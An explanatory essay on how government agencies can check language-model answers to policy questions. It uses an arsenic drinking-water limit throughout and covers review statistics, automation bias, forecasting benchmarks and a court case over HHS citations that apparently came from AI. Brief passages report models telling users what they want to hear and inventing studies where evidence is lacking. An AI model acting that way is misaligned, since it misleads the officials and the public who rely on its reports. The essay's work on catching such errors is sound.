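We can work out what an approval is worth for factual errors, given a few assumptions. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to questions of some kind contain a serious error. A reviewer catches 60% of those errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a serious error and the reviewer passes 40 of them. The reviewer also passes 810 of the 900 sound answers. The chance that an answer contains a serious error after it has passed is therefore

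*40 / (40 + 810) ≈ 4.7%*

One approval cuts the risk by about half. If a second reviewer has the same abilities and makes mistakes independently of the first, 16 bad answers and 729 sound ones pass both reviews, which leaves a risk of 16/745, or about 2.1%.

Reviewers from one field are unlikely to be independent, since they have read the same papers and learned the same methods. Suppose that 25 of the 100 bad answers contain errors that nobody in the field would notice, and that each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 75. Each reviewer still catches 60 of the 100 bad answers, but 28 now pass both reviews, so the remaining risk is 28/757, or about 3.7%. A third reviewer from the same field would not reduce this risk. The 25 answers with hidden errors would pass again, and the third reviewer would wrongly reject some more of the sound answers, so the risk among answers that passed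 all three reviews would be about 3.8%.

| Outcome of the review | Chance of a serious error |
|---|---|
| No review | 10% |
| One reviewer approves | 4.7% |
| Two independent reviewers approve | 2.1% |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots approve | 3.7% |
| Of two independent reviewers, one approves and one rejects | 23% |

Under these assumptions, one approval and one rejection together more than double the original risk, as the last row shows. They don't cancel out because reviewers rarely reject sound answers, which makes a rejection stronger evidence than an approval.

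These figures all assume that 10% of the answers contain a serious error. If 40% did, the risk would be about 23% after one approval and 12% after two independent ones. For difficult open-ended questions, 40% may be closer to the truth. Arnal and colleagues' graders failed the best model's answers to 43% of such questions, although an answer can fail a checklist without containing a serious error. Nobody knows the right starting figure for the arsenic question, because it depends on the model's conditional reliability.

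An agency can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. Staff could insert deliberate mistakes into copies of old analyses, such as a cost in the wrong year's dollars or a citation that doesn't support its claim, and count how many the reviewers find. If a reviewer finds 12 out of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%, which is a wide range but better than a guess. The test can't measure blind spots that staff and reviewers share, because staff can only insert mistakes that somebody has thought of.

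### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

A reviewer may catch fewer errors after reading a confident answer than when working alone. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, warns that a model's polish and air of authority can produce automation bias in agency staff, and that review may become a formality even when staff have enough time for it. Suppose that reading the model's answer first lowers the share of errors a reviewer catches from 60% to 30%, and the share of sound answers wrongly rejected from 10% to 5%. An approval then reduces the risk of error only from 10% to 7.6%, though the file would still record that an expert had approved the answer.

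These percentages are only illustrative, but the experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. They also suggest that people can be too suspicious, since participants who questioned a model did slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. A good review should therefore help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones, which urging them to be sceptical may not do.

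Most of those participants were not specialists in the subjects they were judging, and specialists should do better. But the Chinese study suggests that specialists also have trouble with persuasive answers, because a proposal full of precise figures and foreign precedents looks like careful work. Checking whether the figures are realistic takes far longer. The graders in the studies above also saw several answers side by side, so a point missing from one answer might appear in another. An agency's reviewer usually doesn't have this advantage.

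### How to organise the review

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, describes models producing a first view of the evidence, which experts then interrogate. This order is efficient and may be good enough for routine work, but for a question like the arsenic limit, it would be safer for the experts to answer first. The guide also mentions using models to question people's interpretations and find their biases, which fits better with having the experts answer first.

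A toxicologist would write down an estimate of the cancer risk at 10 micrograms, with a range, before seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who has already written "about 30 extra cases per 10,000 people" will notice if the model's estimate is 3, but one who sees the 3 first may look for reasons to think it plausible. If a full answer would take months, the reviewers can instead list what any good answer has to address, as EuroExec does in its checklists. For arsenic, the list might include the delay between exposure and death and the households served by very small water systems.

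When a model's answer differs from everything the experts wrote, it may contain something they overlooked. *IdeaTaste* gives some reason for doubt: reviewers gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. But those reviewers were judging how likely an idea was to succeed, and experts can underrate unfamiliar ideas. The model's unusual suggestions should therefore be checked separately, without assuming they are brilliant or foolish.

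Next, the reviewers should judge the answer in parts. EuroExec graders agreed more on specific questions than on broad ones. Two graders' scores for the same answer had a correlation of 0.52 on a checklist, compared with 0.29 on general qualities. In the arsenic case, a toxicologist can check the risk estimate, an engineer the cost of treatment and a lawyer the reading of the statute. Each should be able to say "I can't tell" about a part. If the toxicologist just approves the whole document, the official may take this as approval of cost figures that no engineer has checked. Someone also has to check how the parts fit together, because two errors can cancel out and leave a plausible total.

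Reviewers should see the prompts as well as the answers, as Ascher recommends. A model's answers tend to match what the user wants to hear, and over a long conversation they may start to rely on the user's assumptions as if they were established facts. An answer that recommends 10 is weaker evidence for that limit if staff asked for the strongest case for 10 than if they asked for the best limit. The agency should also keep the answers it rejects. If staff asked 15 times and forwarded only the reply they liked, a reviewer who sees just that reply and its prompt can't detect the selection.

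Finally, the agency should assign someone to argue against the answer. Ascher suggests that a model can play devil's advocate, and it may well find objections quickly. But a person should be responsible for the role, because a model from the same family may share the original model's mistakes. The critic should identify specific errors that others can check, since general doubts could lead the official to distrust the sound parts of the answer too.

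After the reviewers record their separate verdicts, they should discuss and then revise them, as in the *TASTE* study. Discussion can clear up a misreading in minutes. The agency should keep both sets of verdicts, because four reviewers who agreed from the start provide stronger evidence than four who agreed after a senior colleague spoke.

### Answers that cost too much to check

A review like this takes so much effort that using a model may not be worthwhile. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take at least about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading the decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with every relevant precedent would be much harder, because the lawyer would have to find and read them all.

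The time needed to check a model's answer depends partly on the answer. A lawyer can check an answer that a particular case conflicts with the rule by reading only that case, but has to repeat the search to check an answer that no case conflicts. Agencies can therefore benefit from using a model to look for problems, since finding a real one may save the rule and a false alarm wastes only an hour. But staff shouldn't conclude from an empty list that there are no problems.

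A model's summary of public comments is harder to validate. EPA received more than 1,100 comments on its arsenic proposal, and some exposed mistakes in its count of water systems. A model could summarise them all in minutes, but staff would have to read every one to be certain that it had missed nothing important. Ascher suggests testing models on comments from past rules, where the agency can compare the results with its own analysis, or checking whether a summary includes the comments that staff already consider significant. These tests are sensible, but they measure average performance. A single comment from an unknown commenter may reveal an error, and a random sample of 100 comments would include it only about 9% of the time. A court can strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to a significant comment, so Ascher concludes that agencies may have to do without a model for this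 task if they can't check its work.

Applied strictly, the rule excludes the answer the official started with, because reviewers could verify that 10 micrograms is the right limit only by repeating the whole analysis of risks, costs and benefits. The model's number can't replace that work. It can still be a second opinion if the agency has done its own analysis, since staff could use a large difference between the two to decide what to recheck. Many parts of the analysis also pass Ascher's test easily, such as a summary of one study or a calculation that staff can rerun in a spreadsheet.

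Ascher also recommends more review where a mistake would do more harm, and limiting an agency's use of models to what its staff can review. If reviewers can properly examine 20 pages a day, an agency that generates 200 a day leaves 180 unchecked.

### Why trust the experts?

An advocate of the model might object that this holds it to an unfair standard. Nobody has a record of correct arsenic limits, so an agency trusts its toxicologists because of their degrees, publications and success on other problems. If the model's score on other questions can't validate its answer, then an expert's work on other questions shouldn't validate the expert's approval of that answer. The model's record may even be better evidence, since testers have marked its answers to thousands of questions and few experts have taken such a test. The *TASTE* researchers agreed only 53% of the time before their discussion,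 which gives little reason to trust any one researcher's judgment.

Neither a professor's title nor a model's benchmark score guarantees a correct answer, so an agency should test its experts too. Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, tests experts who give numerical estimates. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. For each quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. They then give estimates for the policy question, and the organisers combine these, giving more weight to experts whose test ranges were well calibrated and reasonably narrow. Experts whose calibration is poor enough may get no weight.

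Even ten test questions can reveal overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, the chance that four or more of ten will miss it is about 1.3%. An expert who misses four is therefore almost certainly giving ranges that are too narrow. This matters for arsenic because a regulator needs to know both the risk estimate and its uncertainty.

The agency can give a model the same test and combine its estimates with the experts' on the same terms. The test has the same weakness for both, because the organisers can only ask questions whose answers they know. For arsenic, they might ask about concentrations that a laboratory has just measured in wells, or unpublished cancer rates from a registry, but they cannot ask for the true risk at 10 micrograms. They have to assume that an expert or model that estimates the known quantities well will also estimate that risk well,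 which is again a choice of reference class. The method also does not address how much a country should pay to prevent a cancer.

One reply to the objection is that experts are accountable. An expert signs a report, answers questions about it and may lose their reputation if they are careless. Ascher lists professional accountability among the things that models lack. Accountability gives experts a reason to be careful and gives the public someone to question, but it doesn't make any particular verdict correct. An official who signs off a model's answer is also accountable for it.

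Experts and models can both explain their reasoning, models often at greater length, but either explanation may not reflect what actually led to the conclusion. It matters more whether somebody else can check the reasons. If the case for a straight-line risk curve rests on published data and stated assumptions, other scientists can examine it, whether it came from an expert or a model. If an expert says only "in my experience, 10 is about right," the agency has no better grounds for accepting that number than if a model had produced the same sentence.

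The more convincing argument for expert review is that experts tend to make different mistakes from models. A second check removes more risk when its errors are independent of the first's, so a moderately reliable expert may catch more of a model's errors than a slightly better second model would. Experts often know things that aren't written down, such as which small water systems can't find a qualified operator. They also differ from one another, as the homelessness study found, so a whole panel is less likely to miss the same problem.

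Reviewers can easily lose their independence if they use a language model themselves. If a toxicologist asks a model to summarise the arsenic literature before writing a review, the review may omit whatever the summary omitted, even though the toxicologist never saw the answer under review. The agency should ask its reviewers which models they used and for what, and should have at least one of them work from the original studies.

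## Judging an answer by its consequences

Expert reviewers judge an answer mainly by the reasons behind it. An agency can also judge an answer by what would happen if the agency acted on it, or by what happened when somebody acted on a similar one. Considering these consequences helps the agency decide how much checking an answer needs, since a mistake that costs $10,000 needs less checking than one that costs $300 million a year. But somebody has to predict the consequences first, and the consequences of a drinking water limit may never become clear.

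### How much checking is worth

A hypothetical substance in drinking water is either mild or dangerous. A strict limit costs $200 million a year either way. A lax limit costs $20 million a year if the substance is mild and $500 million if it is dangerous, mostly because people die.

To compare the limits, the agency can calculate the expected loss of each one, which is the average of its possible losses, weighted by how likely they are. If *p* is the chance that the substance is dangerous, then in millions of dollars a year

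*expected loss of the lax limit = 20 × (1 − p) + 500 × p = 20 + 480p*

The strict limit always costs 200, so it is better once 480*p* exceeds 180, which happens when *p* is above 37.5%.

If *p* is 20%, the lax limit has an expected loss of $116 million, so the agency should choose it. Now suppose a study could establish whether the substance is mild or dangerous before the agency decides. If the study found it mild (an 80% chance), the agency would keep the lax limit and lose $20 million. If the study found it dangerous (a 20% chance), the agency would adopt the strict limit and lose $200 million. The expected loss with the study is therefore $56 million, down from $116 million, so the study is worth up to $60 million a year.

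| Chance of danger | Better limit | Value of learning the truth ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lax | 15 |
| 20% | Lax | 60 |
| 37.5% | Equal | 112.5 |
| 80% | Strict | 36 |
| 95% | Strict | 9 |

The lax limit is the better choice when the chance of danger is 20%, and the strict limit is better when it is 80%. In both cases, the better choice has a 20% chance of turning out wrong. Learning the truth is worth more in the first case because wrongly choosing the lax limit costs an extra $300 million, compared with $180 million for wrongly choosing the strict one.

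Validation should therefore test whether the chance of danger is above 37.5%. If a model's estimate is 5% and a toxicologist's is 15%, the two differ by a factor of three, but both favour the lax limit. Estimates of 30% and 45% are proportionally closer, but the difference matters much more because they favour different limits.

Real checks are imperfect, and some are worth nothing because they can't change the decision. Suppose the chance of danger is 20% and the agency asks a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. If the reviewer reports danger, the chance rises to 50%, which justifies the strict limit. This review is worth about $19 million a year. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, a report of danger raises the chance to 27%, and the agency should choose the lax limit whatever the reviewer reports. The reviewer has to be right more than about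 71% of the time for the review to affect the decision.

Checking also takes time. If a lax limit is already in force and the chance of danger is 60%, waiting a year for a study costs an expected $108 million more than adopting the strict limit at once. The agency can avoid most of that cost by adopting the strict limit while the study runs, if it can easily reverse the decision later.

### Putting a price on harm

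The 37.5% threshold depends on a value judgment. Suppose the $500 million consists of the $20 million that the lax limit costs anyway and 80 deaths valued at $6 million each, close to the value EPA used for arsenic.

| Value of preventing a death | Loss from a lax limit if the substance is dangerous ($ million a year) | Chance of danger that justifies the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 260 | 75% |
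| $6 million | 500 | 37.5% |
| $12 million | 980 | 19% |

At a 20% chance of danger, someone who values preventing a death at $12 million should choose the strict limit, while someone who values it at $6 million should choose the lax one. A model's recommendation is therefore hard to assess unless it includes the value the model used. An official who disagrees with that value can then recalculate the threshold without asking the model again.

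### When nobody agrees on a probability

Sometimes nobody can defend a single figure for the chance of harm. The legal scholar Sunstein (2014) describes regulators who face wide ranges of possible costs and benefits and cannot say how likely the values within those ranges are.

The experts may not need to agree on the exact chance. If all their estimates fall between 5% and 30%, the lax limit is better throughout that range.

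If the range crosses the threshold, or if nobody will give a range, the agency can choose the limit with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. The regret is $300 million if the agency picks the lax limit and the substance is dangerous, and $180 million if it picks the strict limit and the substance is mild. Under this rule, the agency would pick the strict limit.

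The rule needs no probabilities, so it would select the strict limit even if the chance of danger were one in a million. Partial knowledge of that chance can reverse the result. Suppose the experts agree only that it is between 20% and 50%. The strict limit's expected loss is $84 million higher than the lax limit's at 20%, and $60 million lower at 50%. The strict limit now has the larger worst-case expected regret, $84 million compared with $60 million, so the agency should choose the lax one.

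The result also depends on which options are compared. An intermediate limit that costs $100 million if the substance is mild and $300 million if it is dangerous would have a worst regret of $100 million, so it would beat both other limits. An official who asks a model to choose between two limits should also ask whether there is a better third one.

### How far apart the arsenic estimates were

Sunstein (2001), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, calculated the benefits of EPA's arsenic rule under various reasonable assumptions. The rule might save anywhere from 0 to 112 lives a year, and its monetary benefits might range from nothing to $560 million. The introduction to an August 2001 draft gives a range of $10 million to $1.2 billion, so even the ends of the range were uncertain. EPA's cost estimate of $180 million a year is well inside both ranges.

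At EPA's value of $6.1 million for each death prevented, and ignoring all other benefits, a rule that costs $180 million a year has to prevent about 30 deaths a year for its benefits to match its cost. EPA estimated that the rule would prevent 21 to 30. Checking should concentrate on the assumptions that could move this estimate well above or below 30.

Much of the spread comes from the dose-response curve. A toxicology textbook that Sunstein quotes describes models that all fit the existing evidence but differ 70,000-fold in their predicted response at low doses. The Cato Institute's *Costly Benefit* argues that the body can metabolise small amounts of arsenic, so the risk at those levels should be almost zero and EPA's straight line overstates it. The National Research Council, by contrast, raised its risk estimates in 2001. An official who asked a language model for the number of lives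 saved could have received 5, 25 or 100, each with a respectable argument.

Sunstein concluded that there was "no obviously right decision" and that courts should defer to an agency that had been open and reasonable. A water industry lawyer could plausibly have attacked any new limit as too strict, and an environmental lawyer could have attacked almost any limit as too lax. Sunstein still thought the calculation worth doing because it shows where reasonable people differ. It also shows what information is missing. EPA had not worked out whether poor households would mostly gain or lose, and Sunstein's preliminary analysis suggested that the largest costs would fall on people with incomes well below the median. An official can get some of the same benefit from a model by asking for the range of results and asking which assumption, if changed, would most alter the recommendation.

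### Predicting how people respond

The consequences of a policy often depend on how people respond to it. Researchers can test predictions of these responses against experiments in which one group gets a treatment, such as a message or a cash grant, and another group does not. The difference between the groups' outcomes is the treatment effect.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, adds that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization does not explain the result. But the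 predictions systematically overestimated the size of the effects. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

A high correlation mainly shows that a model can distinguish larger effects from smaller ones. An agency that compares benefits with costs also needs the sizes to be right. If a model doubled every effect, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the true effects, but a programme with benefits of $100 million would appear to have benefits of $200 million. An agency might then approve the programme even if it cost $150 million.

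GPT-4 also did worse at reproducing interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a project by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are common in policy. For example, a filter that works well in a city may fail in a village that has no trained operator.

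Newer models predict the sizes of treatment effects fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the advance plans of economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the 862 most recent questions, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which is about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. By comparison, using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082. But a few papers account for much of the models' error.

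Vivalt also asked the models for ranges with an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. An agency could use such ranges to decide which trials to run. Suppose a training programme is worth its cost if its effect is above 0.10. A trial probably won't change the decision if the model's range is 0.15 to 0.25, but it might if the range is 0.02 to 0.22. Vivalt likewise suggests directing research to uncertain effects where an answer could change a policy.

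This is good evidence for questions about grants, training and school programmes, but weaker evidence for questions about arsenic, because nobody can randomly assign people to drink arsenic for forty years. Vivalt's studies were feasible and had been described in detail beforehand, which may make their results the easiest to predict.

A study of pensions in China comes closer to a national policy, but the model's task was easier than it may sound. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict whether workers without regular employment had joined a pension scheme, and which one. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.93 on records held out of training from the same survey and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys.

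The records showed whether each worker had contributed before, and for how many years. One woman had paid into the scheme for eight years without a break, and the correct prediction was that she would continue. A model can get many cases like this right by assuming that people carry on as before. A ministry that plans to double the minimum contribution needs to know who would stop, but the researchers leave such policy changes to future work.

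### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

AI systems have also caught up with skilled people at forecasting events. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It adds that an AI system may just copy the prediction market prices it is given. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the institute also acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with age.

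Another contest, which used fresh human forecasts, gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

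An official could reasonably ask one of these systems whether Congress will amend the Safe Drinking Water Act next year. But choosing a limit requires a different kind of forecast, about what the limit would change. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, separates two steps: conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if some condition holds, and causal forecasts, which estimate what the condition itself will cause. A model might correctly predict less cancer in towns with strict limits, when the reason is that those towns are richer and have fewer smokers. Alexander also reports that in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

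Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can see the same country with and without a policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulations, which the researchers could restart from the same point and run about a thousand times for each version of events. In one simulation, models read a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people, then forecast how many more would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the main comparison did better than a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine, and models that were stronger in general tended to do better.

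However, when forecasting how the epidemic would develop without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 language models beat a much older method, a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. If an agency already has a reasonable scientific model of a process, it should compare a language model's forecast with the scientific model's result.

Lee and colleagues found two further errors that matter for safety limits. In a simulated city, every model overestimated rare events. Events with an average chance of 1.5% received average forecasts between 5% and 30%, depending on the model. The models also underestimated how high growing quantities could go. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead on historical American measles records, cases exceeded the models' upper level 82% of the time, when they should have exceeded it at most 25% of the time. An agency that relied on such forecasts might worry too much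 about unlikely accidents and prepare too little for a growing epidemic. The simulations used low reasoning settings, so the same models may do better at higher ones.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Agencies predict the cost of major rules in advance, so they can later compare those predictions with what people paid. *Saving Lives* (2008), an article on lifesaving regulation, proposes validating predictions of both costs and benefits this way.

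An agency can use the comparison to correct new predictions. Suppose it reviews 20 of its rules and finds that they cost 80% of the predicted amount on average, with most between 50% and 110%. If the same pattern held for arsenic, EPA's $180 million estimate would become about $144 million, with a likely range of $90 million to $198 million. The agency could also give a model the files for the same 20 rules and see whether its predictions are closer to the actual costs than the agency's were.

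Actual costs can be hard to establish. A water company's accounts may combine the new filters with repairs it would have made anyway. Companies that want a looser rule have a reason to report high costs. If the agency weakened a rule after predicting its cost, a low final bill doesn't show that the prediction was too high. It therefore helps to compare predicted and actual figures separately for each component, such as the number of systems that needed treatment and the price of each filter.

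Benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody can count the cancers a rule prevented. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the reference answer. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests predictions about five policy changes that affected a fact-checking feature on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Its reference answers compare actual activity with a statistical projection, based on earlier activity, of what would have happened without each change. Activity more than 20% above the projection counts as an increase. If the projection is wrong, a model that correctly predicted the real effect could lose marks.

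### Testing a model on past decisions

An agency can test a model on past decisions instead of waiting for the consequences of a new one. Staff give the model the evidence that officials had at the time, ask it to predict what each option would lead to, and compare its answer with what happened.

The main flaw of these tests is that the model's training data may already include the outcome, as it does for current models with arsenic. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2000 may not help, because later knowledge can influence an answer without appearing in it. Calling arsenic "substance A" doesn't help much either if the file describes contaminated wells in southwestern Taiwan. Forecasting research has the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that claim to show AI beating superforecasters, because they used questions whose answers were already available,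 and many of them report that information leaked.

The best remedy is to keep later information away from the model. Vivalt did this by using only results that came out after each model's training data ended, and by excluding papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts. The models also had to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample but some for the excluded papers, which shows that excluding those papers was necessary. Vivalt also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best, in case their results were in its training data. The remaining predictions still beat the average of the other papers. Lee and colleagues note that web searches restricted to earlier dates can still return later information, so testers have to be careful with those too.

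Testers can check a model's predictions about economics experiments against recent results, but the cancers that a new drinking water limit prevents may be decades away. To test a model on such slow consequences, developers would have to train one only on text from before an old decision. For example, a model trained on text up to 1998 could estimate the cancer risk from arsenic, and testers could compare its estimate with the National Research Council's 2001 estimate. This would show whether the model can anticipate later scientific opinion, though that opinion may also be wrong. The tested model would also differ from the one the agency uses, because it would have less text to learn from.

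The choice of old cases can bias the results. If staff pick only substances that became notorious, such as asbestos and lead, a model that always recommends the strictest limit will score well. The test should therefore include alarms that proved false. Staff should also ask the model for predictions, not just recommendations, because they can observe the consequences of only the chosen option. For example, the United States adopted a limit of 10, so nobody knows what would have happened under 5.

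Even a clear outcome is weak evidence of the quality of one decision. In the invented example, a careful official chooses the lax limit when the chance of danger is 20%, and a careless one chooses it when the chance is 50%. The careful choice turns out well 80% of the time and the careless one 50%. If we start by assuming that either official is equally likely to have made the decision, a good outcome raises the chance that the careful one made it to only 62%. Ten good outcomes in a row would raise it to 99%, but a unique question has only one outcome. The same reasoning applies to a model whose recommendation turned out well.

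### Pilots, stages and later review

The agency can reduce how much it has to predict by trying the answer on a small scale first. For arsenic, it could install filters in 30 small water systems chosen at random and compare them with 30 similar systems without the filters. Within a couple of years it would know what the filters cost, how often they failed and whether local staff could run them. Small systems would be the best place to pilot the filters because their costs per household are the highest.

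A pilot would not show how many cancers the limit prevents. Suppose 100,000 people would have about 80 relevant cancers a year, and a stricter limit would prevent four of them. Over ten years, the protected group would have about 760 cancers and a comparison group of the same size about 800. Chance alone would produce a gap of 40 or more, in either direction, about a third of the time. A real pilot would be even less informative, because most cancers in those ten years would result from exposure before the limit took effect. A successful pilot could therefore confirm a model's cost estimate and leave its estimate of the benefits as uncertain as before.

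Introducing a rule in stages has similar advantages on a larger scale. The agency might start with the largest systems, where treatment costs each household least, and use what it learns before extending the rule to the smallest. If it randomizes the order within each size group, it can compare systems already under the rule with those still waiting. But people served by the waiting systems keep drinking the more contaminated water, so a delay makes sense only if the early results could change what the agency does later.

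A later review limits how long a mistake lasts. In the invented example, a lax limit on a dangerous substance costs an extra $300 million a year, or $6 billion over 20 years. If a review leads the agency to correct the mistake after four years, the extra loss is $1.2 billion. An agency that can count on such a review can accept somewhat more uncertainty at the start. For arsenic, a review that only compares regional cancer rates would probably miss the effect, so reviewers would have to look for new toxicological evidence, as the National Research Council did. A limit that proves too strict is hard to undo, because the water companies will already have bought the equipment.

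Before the rule takes effect, the agency should decide what it will measure and when, and which results would lead it to change the limit. Otherwise officials may choose whichever measure makes their decision look good. The agency should also keep the model's separate predictions of cost, exposure and risk, because it can check the price of a filter within a year or two, long before anyone learns more about the cancer risk.

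## What happened when governments relied on model output

Officials have used language models to draft rules and bills and to help decide which grants to cancel. In the best-documented failure, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) supported new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy with studies that apparently do not exist. A federal judge blocked the rules in August 2026.

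### Studies that nobody could find

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010. Three quarters of the grant money is reserved for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluations have found effective, and the rest for developing and testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 HHS invited applications under new conditions. Grantees would have to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body works. HHS cited journal articles for its claim that girls who learn body literacy "are much more likely to remain abstinent" than girls who do not.

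Two counties, a Planned Parenthood organisation and a non-profit that promotes sex education sued on 14 July. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the articles, and in a motion filed the next day the plaintiffs told the court that several appeared not to exist. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers represent three of the plaintiffs, has published the motion. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) breaks down what Talmor found, and Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes a news report that gives the same counts of missing and misplaced articles.

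| Citations | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| 2 | No such article in any journal |
| 3 | Not in the journal HHS named; the same authors had published similar titles elsewhere, but those articles did not support HHS's claims |
| 2 | The plaintiffs did not challenge these |

One of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it for a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex. HHS cited another, a review of family planning methods based on fertility tracking, for the claim about abstinence.

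Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" for which HHS cited them, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His inference from the type of error is reasonable, because a careless person might put a real article in the wrong journal but would rarely make up a whole article by accident. We can't tell from the errors which model somebody used, what they asked it, or whether anyone at HHS checked the reply.

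The remark comes from Cooper's 61-page opinion. A separate one-page order, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling and did not mention AI. Georgetown Law (2026) lists both documents under 19 August. Techdirt's headline is wrong because the court did not tell HHS to stop using AI for anything.

### How much the false citations mattered

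The policy would probably have been legally vulnerable even with accurate citations. Cooper wrote that HHS could form its own views on teenage pregnancy, but could not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that HHS had not explained. According to Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, he also relied on evidence, unrebutted by HHS, that abstinence-only teaching generally fails to reduce teenage pregnancy. Another judge had struck down a similar HHS policy in October 2025, finding that HHS had offered no reasoning or evidence for it.

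HHS had also acknowledged in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Few programmes could have taught the subject in a standard form, so rigorous evaluations of them were unlikely to exist. Yet Congress had reserved most of the money for programmes supported by such evaluations. If an official asks a model for studies that support an untested claim, the model should say there are none. A model that tends to name studies anyway is most likely to invent them where real evidence is missing. Nobody has shown that this happened at HHS, but it would explain why the false citations appeared in support of a claim with so little research behind it.

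The ruling is preliminary. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) says the government hardly defended the policy on its merits and promised that a later review of the record would show sound reasoning. This is an opponent's summary, and HHS may still produce better evidence. In September the two sides were arguing over a request to hold the programme's funds.

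The ruling also left much of the damage in place. Three days after publishing the notices, HHS had cancelled 53 existing grants, worth roughly $68 million according to NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump's Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. Cooper did not restore them because he was unsure his court had the power to do so, K-12 Dive reports. The Planned Parenthood organisation announced ten layoffs. King County in Washington State had to stop a study of sex education for young men after three years, and expects most of that work to go to waste. These losses can't be blamed on invented studies, because HHS gave other reasons in the cancellation letters, such as its belief that some courses "normalize adolescent sexual activity".

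### What a check would have caught

HHS could have looked up all seven citations in an afternoon, and it had reason to. Its May 2025 report on Americans' health, known as the MAHA report, also cited studies that readers could not find, and many people suspected at the time that AI had written parts of it. A year later, HHS either still had no routine citation check or had one that did not work.

Checking whether an article supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists, because somebody has to read it. Judging whether it is strong enough evidence for a national policy also requires knowledge of the field. An agency that checks only that its sources exist will catch the most embarrassing errors but may miss more harmful ones.

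Suppose a model recommends an arsenic limit of 10 micrograms per litre and cites the studies of villages in southwestern Taiwan. The studies exist, appeared in the journals cited, and do link arsenic to cancer. The answer passes every quick check, but it may still underestimate the cancer risk in the United States, as EPA did while citing real research.

### Drafting safety rules with Gemini

The US Transportation Department planned to use a model much more openly, drafting regulations with its own version of Gemini. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding.

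At a demonstration attended by more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule and its reasons. One employee recalled that the output seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part people have to obey. In the arsenic rule, that text sets the limit at 10.

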